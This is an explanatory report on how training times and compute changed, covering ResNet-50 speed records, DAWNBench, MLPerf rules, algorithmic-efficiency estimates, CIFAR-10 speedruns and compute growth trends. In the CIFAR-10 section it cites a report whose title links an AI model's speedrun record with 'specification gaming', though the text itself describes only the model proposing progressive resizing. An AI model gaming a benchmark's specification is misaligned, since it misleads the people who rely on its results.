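| Nov 2017 | Google | 128, then 256 TPU v2 | 8,192, then 16,384 | under 30 minutes | 76.1% | 96 |
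| Nov 2017 | Preferred Networks | 1,024 P100 | 32,768 | 15 minutes | 74.9% | 255 |
| July 2018 | Tencent | 2,048 P40 | 65,536 | 6.6 minutes | 75.8% | 225 |
| Nov 2018 | Sony | 2,176 V100 | 34,816, then 69,632 | 224 seconds | 75.0% | 135 |
| Nov 2018 | Google | 1,024 TPU v3 | 32,768 | 2.2 minutes | 76.3% | 38 |
| Dec 2018 | Google | 1,024 TPU v3 | 65,536 | 1.8 minutes | 75.2% | 31 |
| 2019 | Sony | up to 3,456 V100 | 55,296 | 122 seconds | 75.3% | up to 117 |
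| March 2019 | Fujitsu | 2,048 V100 | 81,920 | 74.7 seconds | 75.1% | 42 |
| By 2020 | Google | 1,024 TPU v3 | – | 67 seconds | – | 19 |
| 2021 | NVIDIA | A100 | – | about 24 seconds | 75.9% | – |

### Keeping large batches accurate

Most of these teams used batches well above 8,192, the size at which the Facebook team's accuracy began to fall. Codreanu, Podareanu and Saletore (2017), in *Scale out for large minibatch SGD*, reduced this loss of accuracy by changing the training schedule. They lowered the learning rate linearly instead of in three sudden steps. They also halved the weight decay for most of the run, then restored it for the last few epochs and stopped distorting the training images. With batches of 32,768, their network reached 75.3% in 42 minutes. Their 28-minute run used larger batches and was less accurate. It used many chip-hours partly because a Xeon Phi has about half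 the peak speed of a P100.

Google's team increased the batch size during training. Engineers normally lower the learning rate as training goes on, partly to reduce the effect of noise in the gradients. Increasing the batch size also reduces this effect, and it requires fewer updates. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) describes a run with batches of 8,192 for 30 epochs and 16,384 for the other 60. The run reached 76.1% accuracy in about 9,400 updates, compared with 14,100 for batches of 8,192 throughout. Using batches of 16,384 from the start cut the time to 22 minutes, but accuracy fell to 75.0%.

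Akiba and colleagues found that the main difficulty came at the start of training, so they began with RMSprop, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and gradually switched to ordinary updates. They also changed how the network calculates the averages that batch normalisation uses at test time. Each chip usually keeps a running average from its own images, but with so few updates these averages became inaccurate. The team instead averaged the figures from the latest batch across all the chips.

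In *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2018) combined 16-bit arithmetic with LARS, which gives each layer its own learning rate. Some of those rates were outside the range of 16-bit numbers, so Tencent's system converted weights and gradients to 32 bits before applying LARS. With batches of about 65,000, they reported 73.2% accuracy without LARS and 76.2% with it. However, You and colleagues had reported the same 73.2% with LARS at that batch size, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of LARS.

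Sony and Fujitsu added label smoothing. At Fujitsu, Yamazaki and colleagues also tried many ways of lowering the learning rate before choosing one. Their final run had only 1,440 updates. Accuracy fell below 74.9% when they tried batches larger than 81,920.

### Exchanging gradients among thousands of chips

On thousands of chips, adding up gradients in a single ring takes too many steps, and the pieces of data become too small to use the network links efficiently. Tencent's system divided its chips into groups. Each group added up its gradients on one leading chip, the leaders exchanged totals in a ring, and each leader sent the result back to its group. For 1,024 chips in groups of 16, the number of steps is:

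one ring: 2 × (1,024 − 1) = 2,046

groups of 16: 4 × (16 − 1) + 2 × (64 − 1) = 186

The leaders still have to exchange complete sets of gradients. Mikami, Suganuma and colleagues (2018), in *Massively Distributed SGD*, avoided this by arranging Sony's GPUs in a grid. The GPUs in each row first add up their gradients so that each one holds a different slice of the row's total. Each column then adds up its slices, and the rows share the finished results. With 3,456 GPUs in rows of 72 and columns of 48, this takes:

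2 × (72 − 1) + 2 × (48 − 1) = 236 steps

A single ring would take 6,910 steps. The column stage also moves only 1/72 of the gradients. Google used a similar grid for its 2018 runs.

Many layers have few weights, so sending each layer's gradients separately wastes time. Jia and colleagues packed small sets of gradients together before sending them. Combining all the gradients into one package made training eight times as fast in one test, but the exchange could not begin until the backward pass had finished, so they sent several smaller packages instead. Fujitsu's team sent packages of several megabytes and fixed in advance which layers went into each, so the chips did not have to coordinate before sending them.

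Small delays also matter when a run lasts about a minute. Normally, one process chooses the random starting weights and sends them to all the others. Yamazaki and colleagues instead gave every process the same random seed, so each could generate the same weights itself. They also wrote a GPU program that calculates, for many layers at once, the lengths LARS needs.

Even so, these systems did not use all of their GPUs' capacity. Sony's reached 85% of ideal speed with 1,024 GPUs but 74% with 3,456, and Fujitsu's reached 77% with 2,048. In Sony's 122-second run, the number of images per GPU doubled after 30 epochs while the total batch stayed the same, so half the GPUs must have gone idle at that point.

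Google later cut its time on 1,024 TPU v3 chips to 67 seconds, a result that *Training EfficientNets at Supercomputer Scale* cites. By August 2020, Google had built systems with 4,096 of these chips, according to Kumar and Chen (2020). They describe dividing the weight update among the chips, so that each chip updates only some of the weights instead of all of them.

### Faster runs were often less accurate

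Of the runs up to March 2019, only Facebook's and two of Google's exceeded 75.9% accuracy, the minimum that MLPerf has required since its second round. Among these three, training time fell from an hour to under 30 minutes and then to 2.2 minutes. The 74.7-second run was not accurate enough to meet the MLPerf minimum.

Raising accuracy by one percentage point can take many epochs. Codreanu and colleagues reached 74% in about 50 epochs, but needed 90 for 75% to 76%. Yang You and colleagues cut the training time on 2,048 Xeon Phis from 20 minutes to 14 by training for 64 epochs instead of 90 and accepting 74.9% accuracy. In Fujitsu's log, accuracy was 73.4% four epochs before the end and 75.08% at the end, just above the 74.9% that MLPerf then required.

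### DAWNBench and the cost of training

Stanford's DAWNBench competition ranked entries by cost as well as time. Teams had to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which for ResNet-50 corresponds to about 76% top-1 in Codreanu and colleagues' results. They could choose the network, training method and hardware. These entries come from the list published by Stanford DAWN, the research group that ran it:

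| Date | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2017 | 8 K80 | 10 days 4 hours | $1,112.64 |
| April 2018 | 8 V100 | 2 hours 57 minutes | $72.40 |
| Sept 2018 | 1 Cloud TPU | 2 hours 45 minutes | $12.60 |
| Sept 2018 | 64 V100 | 18 minutes 53 seconds | $61.63 |
| Sept 2018 | 128 V100 | 18 minutes 6 seconds | $118.07 |
| March 2020 | 1 Alibaba server | 21 minutes 38 seconds | $7.43 |
| March 2020 | 16 Alibaba servers | 2 minutes 38 seconds | $14.42 |

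Between October 2017 and March 2020, the training time fell about 5,600-fold, and the cost of the fastest run with a reported cost fell 77-fold. Part of the gain came from replacing ResNet-152, which the 2017 entry trained, with ResNet-50, which needs a third as much arithmetic. Cloud prices also differed between companies.

The cheapest run was not the fastest. Alibaba's 16 servers were 8.2 times as fast as one, at almost twice the cost.

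Because teams could change the training method, these results are a poor comparison of hardware. In May 2019, Huawei reached the target in 2 minutes 43 seconds on 128 V100s, or 5.8 chip-hours. At the best speed NVIDIA reported for one V100 in 2018, those chips could have processed only about 22 epochs of full-size images in that time. Huawei's team must have reduced the work by using fewer epochs than usual, smaller images or some other method. Mattson and colleagues note that DAWNBench allowed methods such as progressive resizing, which trains on small images first and larger ones later.

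### Where the speedup from 2012 to 2019 came from

AlexNet trained in about 132 hours on two chips in 2012, and Fujitsu's ResNet-50 in 74.7 seconds on 2,048 in 2019. The elapsed time fell about 6,400-fold, although ResNet-50 needed more computation. Both networks trained for 90 epochs, so the ratio of their training compute is the ratio of their multiply-adds per image:

4.1 billion / 0.724 billion = 5.7

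The number of useful operations per second therefore rose by about 6,400 × 5.7 = 36,000. This increase divides as follows:

| | AlexNet, 2012 | ResNet-50, 2019 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Peak speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 1.58 | 125 | 79 |
| Utilisation | 33% | 15% | 0.44 |
| Total useful speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 1.05 | 38,000 | 36,000 |

The number of chips contributed a factor of about 1,000, and the speed of each chip with its software contributed a factor of 35. Each chip's peak speed rose 79-fold, but utilisation fell by more than half. The 2019 chips lost time exchanging gradients, the V100's matrix units are hard to keep busy, and each chip had only 40 images per batch.

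AlexNet's utilisation is slightly higher here than the earlier estimate of 31% because this calculation uses the exact number of training images instead of 1.2 million. The main uncertainty is AlexNet's training time. The range of five to six days gives a total increase of 33,000-fold to 39,000-fold. The calculation also assumes that ResNet-50 uses 4.1 billion multiply-adds. With the original version's 3.8 billion, the increase would be 33,000-fold.

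The table omits training methods, but the extra chips would have been much less useful without methods that preserved the model's accuracy at very large batch sizes.

### How MLPerf times a run

MLPerf was designed to make results easier to compare than they were in DAWNBench. In its closed division, every entrant trains the same version of ResNet-50 and can change only certain settings, such as the batch size and learning rate. An open division allows other networks and methods. The accuracy target for ResNet-50 was 74.9% in the first round and 75.9% from the second round on.

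The clock starts when the system first reads any training or validation data, and stops when the network reaches the target on the validation images. Mattson and colleagues list three things that do not count towards the time:

- starting up the system, including checks on the machines
- up to 20 minutes spent creating and compiling the network
- converting the dataset to another file format, though entrants cannot prepare cropped or altered images in advance

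Training time varies from run to run because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Entrants to the MLPerf tests must therefore train ResNet-50 five times. The organisers drop the fastest and slowest times and average the other three. They also adjust results that needed fewer epochs than the reference version does with the same settings, according to *MLPerf Training*, the results page of MLCommons, the consortium that runs the tests. Results for image tests are still uncertain by roughly 2.5% either way.

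NVIDIA reported the 24-second result (0.4 minutes) in the first round of 2021, the fastest time on commercially available hardware. Its most efficient entry used 219 A100-minutes of compute. Even at that efficiency, training in 24 seconds would require about 550 A100s, so the actual system was probably larger.

More chips also explain much of the earlier progress in MLPerf. Between the first two rounds, the number of chips used for the fastest result rose 5.5-fold on average across the tests. Large systems also do extra work, because they train with larger batches, which can require more epochs. In the first round, ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs with batches of 4,000 images and could need more than 80 with batches of 16,000.

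### How long an ordinary run takes

Most users need more time than the records suggest. MLPerf excludes up to 20 minutes for creating and compiling the network, which is 50 times as long as the 24-second record. Fujitsu's team included setup in its 74.7 seconds, and its log shows about six seconds before the first epoch.

The times also exclude the trial runs needed to find good settings. After the first results are in, MLPerf entrants can copy another team's settings and submit again. Someone training a new network on new images has no settings to copy, and would probably choose a smaller batch because it needs less tuning.

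A well-tuned server with eight A100s takes about 27 minutes to train ResNet-50 to the MLPerf target. Cheaper hardware takes much longer. A DAWNBench entry from August 2019 took 12 hours 40 minutes on four GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards and cost $19.

Many users have one chip and train ResNet-50 for the full 90 epochs, which takes 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, this would take about 8.4 hours on an A100, 2.7 hours on an H100 and 39 minutes on a Rubin. The Rubin figure is optimistic, because newer chips are harder to use fully and the software would need tuning for ResNet-50.

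### ResNet-50 leaves MLPerf

MLPerf no longer includes ResNet-50. The last round with the test appears to have been version 4.0, whose entries were due in May 2024. *MLPerf Training Reference Implementations*, MLCommons' official code collection, lists ResNet-50 for version 4.0 but not for 4.1. NVIDIA entered every test in version 4.1 and lists seven, none of them image classification. MLCommons' results page gives version 4.1, from November 2024, as the last round with ResNet-50, apparently by mistake.

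Most of the remaining tests use other kinds of network. In June 2025, MLCommons (2025) added one based on Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. That round, version 5.0, still had one test of a mainly convolutional network, the object detector RetinaNet. It also included Stable Diffusion, an image generator that combines convolution with attention. It is unclear whether RetinaNet remained in version 6.0, released in June 2026.

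## How much less computation do better training methods and architectures need?

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that better network designs and training methods cut the compute needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving it about every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of about nine months for ImageNet networks, but their 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months.

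### Retraining networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, trained public copies of well-known networks and recorded how many epochs each one needed to match the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own AlexNet. They used batches of 256 images and a 90-epoch schedule, with little tuning for individual networks. One of EfficientNet's designers supplied its figures.

The table applies the compute formula to their epoch counts. Their copies of AlexNet and GoogLeNet need slightly more arithmetic than the originals.

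| Network | Year | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Epochs to match AlexNet | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 5.3 × 10^17 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 7.98 | 12 | 7.4 × 10^17 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 3.86 | 8 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 2.2 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 4.8 × 10^16 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 21 |
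| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 44 |

GoogLeNet does more arithmetic per image than AlexNet but needs 8 epochs instead of 90. ShuffleNet, a network for phones that splits even its 1 by 1 filters into groups, needs less arithmetic per image and fewer epochs than AlexNet. EfficientNet-B0 needs half as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet and 1/22 as many epochs.

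The more accurate networks did not always need the least compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11 needed more than AlexNet. ResNet-50 is larger than this target requires. When Hernandez and Brown made it shallower and narrower and trained it on smaller images, its compute fell by a further factor of 2.1.

Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold saving in computation mainly to batch normalisation, shortcut connections, sparser connections, automated design and better-chosen sizes, but they ran few tests to separate the effects of these changes. Batch normalisation was probably important. Its inventors had reported a 14-fold saving in reaching the accuracy of an earlier Inception network, and Hernandez and Brown could not get a ShuffleNet to learn without it.

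The measured saving depends on the training schedule. AlexNet's schedule cut the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs. With such sudden cuts, many newer networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown gave every network except AlexNet a smoother schedule, which often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four but hardly changed final accuracy. The saving also depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and the saving would have been 30-fold if its designers had stopped there.

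Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to train a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell tenfold in about four years. They give the halving time as 17 months, although a tenfold fall in exactly four years would mean one of about 14.

These figures cover only the final training run, not the automated search that produced EfficientNet's design or any trial runs. They also count operations rather than hours. EfficientNets train slowly for the amount of arithmetic they do, so training time on a given chip would fall by less than the operation count.

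### Estimating progress from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu collected the accuracy, training compute and dataset size of 124 published image classifiers, some of them vision transformers, and fitted a formula to the data without retraining any of the models. They left out copies of earlier networks and any network designed by automated search, including EfficientNet.

Their formula treats accuracy as the product of two terms, one for effective compute (C) and one for effective data (D). With the values they estimated, it is:

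top-1 accuracy = S(C) × S(D), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × log(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × years since 2012 + 0.063 × log(training images)

S turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural. Compute is in multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and the number of images is in multiples of its 1.28 million. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. The full model also includes random variation between networks.

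For AlexNet, the year and logarithm terms are all zero, so the predicted accuracy is:

S(0.889) × S(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856 = 60.7%

AlexNet's actual accuracy was about 63%.

A year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × log(2) = 0.107. A year of progress therefore raises C as much as about 1.5 doublings of compute, so the compute needed halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu's headline figure of 8.95 months is the average halving time from refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data.

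The yearly term for data is small and its interval includes zero, so the results don't clearly show that newer methods make better use of the same number of images.

### Dividing the credit

ResNet-50 was more accurate than AlexNet partly because its designers had better methods and partly because it used more compute. How much of the gain is credited to each depends on which is counted first. Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging the credit over every possible order.

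The example below uses the fitted formula to compare AlexNet with a 2015 network trained with 5.6 times as much compute, about what ResNet-50 needs for 90 epochs. "Algorithms" means changing the year in the formula from 2012 to 2015.

| Order | Gain from algorithms | Gain from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms first | 60.7% to 68.8% (8.1 points) | 68.8% to 72.2% (3.4 points) |
| Compute first | 65.1% to 72.2% (7.1 points) | 60.7% to 65.1% (4.4 points) |
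| Average | 7.6 points | 3.9 points |

Algorithms get 66% of the credit in this example, close to the 65% that Erdil and Besiroglu report for the same pair. Their results for other pairs differ widely:

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
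| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

BiT-L is the largest BiT network, pretrained on 300 million images. Algorithms have a smaller share in the later comparisons because compute and data grew quickly between these networks. The smaller share is not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed, since the formula assumes the same progress every year.

The shares are fractions of the gain the formula predicts, not of the measured gain. The formula predicts 72% accuracy for ResNet-50, which actually reaches about 76%. The share assigned to algorithms also includes the effect of anything else that improved steadily over the years.

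Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their dataset is small and that quite different parameter values fit it almost equally well. They assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few networks from the early years to estimate each year separately. They say their results are not evidence that the rate was constant.

### Why the two estimates differ

One explanation Erdil and Besiroglu give is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. They calculated halving times for several levels of top-1 accuracy:

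| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The halving time becomes much shorter at high accuracy because the formula limits how high accuracy can go. With 2012 methods and ImageNet's 1.28 million images, S(D) is 0.856, so accuracy can't exceed about 86% however much compute is used. Near that limit, a slightly better method needs far less compute to reach the same accuracy.

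This shows how much the choice of target matters, but it doesn't explain the gap between 9 and 16 months. For a target accuracy of 60%, slightly below AlexNet's, the formula still gives 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's figure.

Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is software. A retrained AlexNet runs on the same modern libraries as the newer networks, so the comparison leaves out any progress in the libraries. This argument is weaker, because convolution libraries mostly make operations faster, while Hernandez and Brown counted the number of operations. However, software could affect Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate. For some networks, they calculated compute from training time and an assumed utilisation. If better software raised utilisation, later networks used more compute than estimated, and the formula would count the difference as algorithmic progress.

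As far as Hernandez and Brown knew, their copy of AlexNet also had better starting weights than the original. That would have made AlexNet look more efficient and the reduction in computation look smaller.

Estimates from published results can also suffer from selection bias. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the teams with the best methods in a given year also use the most compute, a fitted formula attributes some of the gain from better methods to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If the best methods come from teams with little compute, it overestimates progress. Whitfill's example is language models, but Erdil and Besiroglu's data could have the same problem.

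The two estimates may not really conflict, since 16 months is well inside the interval of 4 to 25.

### Training the same network with less compute

Some savings require no change to the network. Well-tuned MLPerf entries, for example, train ResNet-50 in about half the usual 90 epochs, and so use about half the compute. Much of the reduction comes from lowering the learning rate sooner and tuning the other settings for a shorter run.

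Progressive resizing, the DAWNBench method of starting training with small images, reduces computation because a convolutional layer computes fewer positions on a smaller image. An image 128 pixels wide needs about a third as many multiply-adds as one 224 pixels wide. The teaching and research group fast.ai used this method in its 18-minute DAWNBench run, which NVIDIA reported. That time also depended on the run's 128 V100s, so it doesn't show how much time the smaller images saved.

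The AlgoPerf competition tests training algorithms more directly, by fixing the hardware and timing each algorithm on several different tasks. *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, which describes the first competition, reports 18 entries from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo won the part of the competition in which entrants could specify a range of settings to search. It accounts for how weights affect each other when it chooses each update. Its updates are more complicated than those of popular methods such as Adam, but it still beat them in elapsed time.

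### CIFAR-10 in under two seconds

The most detailed record of training methods comes from a contest on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. The goal is to reach an average test accuracy of 94% in the shortest time on one GPU. DAWNBench set this target in 2017. Lambda's *ResNet9* reports that an early entry by David Page took 79 seconds on one V100, less than half the time the previous year's winner took on eight.

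*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) lists the effect of each change to the training method. The network has seven convolutional layers and 1.97 million weights. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Change | Epochs to 94% | Seconds on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45 | 18.3 |
| Set the first layer's weights from image statistics | 21 | 8.0 |
| Start the other layers by passing their input through | 18 | 6.8 |
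| Raise the learning rate of some bias terms 64-fold | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Use Lookahead, which adds a slower-moving copy of the weights | 12.0 | 4.6 |
| Average predictions over six views of each test image | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Alternate mirrored and unmirrored images | 9.9 | 3.83 |
| Compile the code | 9.9 | 3.29 |

The first change saves the most computation. It sets the filters in the first layer so that their outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and training never changes these weights. The mirroring change is simpler. Training programs usually mirror each image at random, so half the images look the same in two consecutive epochs. Jordan mirrored each image in every other epoch, so any two consecutive epochs include both versions.

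Only the last row is a software improvement, and its figure excludes several minutes of compiling. The six-view averaging happens after training. Without any such averaging, the network reaches only 93.2%.

Most of the changes saved about as many epochs in the finished method as when Jordan added them separately to the 21-epoch version. Initializing the other layers to pass their input through, for example, cut 3 epochs from the 21-epoch version, and removing this change from the finished method added 2.9. Because the savings in epochs roughly add, multiplying the separately measured percentage savings would underestimate the combined effect.

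Later entries were faster still. The contest's code page, *cifar10 airbench*, lists one that takes 2.59 seconds with Muon, a newer method for updating the weights. It also lists a version that reaches 96% accuracy in 27 seconds with 3.1 × 10^15 FLOP, while the ResNet-18 training used in most CIFAR-10 studies takes seven minutes and 32.3 × 10^15 FLOP.

The fastest time is now 1.828 seconds, which the research group Fulcrum reported in 2026 in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. The previous best was 1.98 seconds. Most of the gain came from progressive resizing, which Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 proposed. Training starts with images 24 pixels wide, moves to 28 after a few epochs and ends at the full 32. The smallest images have 56% as many pixels as the full-size ones. The method needs slightly more epochs, but training is still faster overall because the early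 ones take less computation.

These methods may not work as well on other images. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a test score estimates accuracy on new images most reliably when the test images played no part in developing the network. But contestants have spent years tuning their methods to reach 94% on the same 10,000 test images. Jordan did test alternate mirroring on ImageNet and found that it helped when training distorted the images only lightly.

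### Do the gains depend on scale?

Using a single figure such as 44-fold assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Recent work questions this assumption, but nearly all of it concerns language models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, at small scale but helps a lot at large scale.

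In the main experiments, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern features from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the features they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold saving in language models between 2012 and 2023. The combined saving in the experiments was smaller than the product of the separate savings, the opposite of Jordan's result on CIFAR-10.

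They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of language model, at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extended these trends to the compute used in 2023, added other known improvements, and found a total reduction in compute of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that reduction came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of text, both of which save more compute at larger scale.

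The measured difference between LSTMs and transformers is good evidence that savings can depend on scale. The 3,360-fold total is much less certain, because the models had at most 29 million weights and the 2023 compute level is over a million times that of the smallest runs used to fit the trends. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an older version of the paper gave 21,400-fold for 2017 to 2025, or 155-fold with compute held fixed.

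If savings depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large transformers with the same design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it does not grow when compared with ordinary transformers, because the design needs half as much computation as they do at every size.

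*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have found better methods for small runs instead.

Estimates for language models also vary with what they measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, halving every two to three months. Hernandez and Brown also measured catch-up progress, on ImageNet. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that catch-up progress may be faster than progress towards new abilities. Hernandez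 and Brown thought the opposite was likely, because their method gives AlexNet no credit for being the first network to reach its accuracy.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to test scale dependence directly, by comparing old and new methods at several fixed amounts of compute. Neither of the main ImageNet studies did this. Hernandez and Brown used two target accuracies, and Erdil and Besiroglu assumed in their formula that a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale.

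Small training runs on images do show large savings in compute. EfficientNet-B0 matched AlexNet's accuracy with only 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. On CIFAR-10, the best method of 2011 used 26 times as much compute as Jordan's 94% version but reached only 80.5% accuracy.

But some image methods depend on scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Andrej Karpathy's 2022 experiments updating the 1989 digit reader. Modern training techniques cut its error by more than half without extra compute or data, but a tiny vision transformer with the same compute performed poorly.

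## Why have the largest training runs not become shorter?

Developers have mostly used faster systems to train with more computation rather than to finish sooner. The largest runs now last weeks or months, longer than the five to six days AlexNet took in 2012, although a well-equipped team can train ResNet-50 in under a minute.

A system that can finish an old training run quickly can still be far too slow for a new one. OpenAI took about two weeks to train its language model GPT-3, released in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's supercomputer Colossus could repeat that run in under two hours. The Fujitsu cluster that trained ResNet-50 in 74.7 seconds in 2019 would need almost 800 years to match the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

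### Convolutional networks on the same scale

| Run | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 | 2 GPUs, 5–6 days |
| VGG-19 | 2014 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 24 | 4 GPUs, up to 3 weeks |
| Xception | 2016 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 930 | 60 GPUs, 30 days |
| Google's architecture search | 2016 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 4,100 | 800 GPUs, 28 days |
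| ResNet-50, 90 epochs | 2017 | 2.8 × 10^18 | 6 | 8 GPUs, 29 hours |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 300,000 | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 640,000 | about 2 weeks |
| NFNet-F7+ | 2023 | about 2 × 10^22 | about 40,000 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 2 billion | – |

The figures for Xception, the architecture search and AlphaGo Zero come from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. Xception is a Google image classifier. The architecture search trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, using a convolutional network to judge positions and suggest moves.

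The NFNet figure is a rough estimate from the 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours that Google DeepMind reported. Each chip has two cores, so one core has a peak of 137.5 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation:

110,000 × 3,600 seconds × 137.5 trillion × 0.4 = 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP

Between AlexNet and the architecture search, training compute rose about 4,000-fold, while elapsed time rose only fivefold. The extra computation was spread across hundreds of additional chips, which was easy to do because the search's 12,800 networks could train separately.

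AlphaGo Zero's training was also easy to spread across many chips. Most of its computation went into playing games to generate training data, according to Epoch AI, and many games can run at once. The limits on batch size that restrict ResNet-50 matter much less for generating games.

Convolutional image networks have since fallen far behind the largest runs in training compute. NFNet-F7+ used about a seventh as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had six years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, a language model released the same year as the NFNet result, used about a thousand times as much as NFNet-F7+.

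### How fast has training compute grown?

Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is 18.2 doublings in just over five years. They counted operations where they could and otherwise estimated compute from training time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. The two methods give results that differ by 7% for AlexNet and about 40% for neural architecture search, but these differences are small compared with a 300,000-fold increase.

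*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a larger dataset of 123 systems and found slower growth, with training compute doubling every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022 (95% interval 4.9 to 6.7). For the 25 image systems in the data, which go back to 2009, the doubling time was 6.0 months. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months and about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months.

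The 2018 estimate, a doubling time of 3.4 months, showed faster growth mainly because of the period it covered. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 systems. The 2018 estimate therefore described those years reasonably well but was a poor guide to the whole decade.

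The choice of systems also mattered, because Amodei and Hernandez had only 15 and looked for well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. Sevilla and colleagues think a separate group of exceptionally expensive runs began in late 2015 with the first AlphaGo, when large companies became willing to pay far more for a single result. A trend line that starts among ordinary runs and ends among the expensive ones is steeper than the long-term growth of either group. The compute used in ordinary runs doubled every 5.7 months over the whole period, while the compute used in the expensive ones doubled about every ten months.

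This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the largest runs by eye and then chose a numerical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. They also consider a single trend that slowed, from a doubling every 3.7 months before the end of 2017 to one every 4.5 months afterwards. Both rates are faster than the 5.7-month doubling for the full period, which is possible only because the second fitted line starts roughly 20 times lower than the first one ends. Systems vary so much in compute that doubling times fitted over four or five years depend heavily on which systems fall near the ends of the period.

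The compute used in the largest training runs almost stopped growing for a while after AlphaGo Zero. Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3, two and a half years later, had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have increased about 550-fold.

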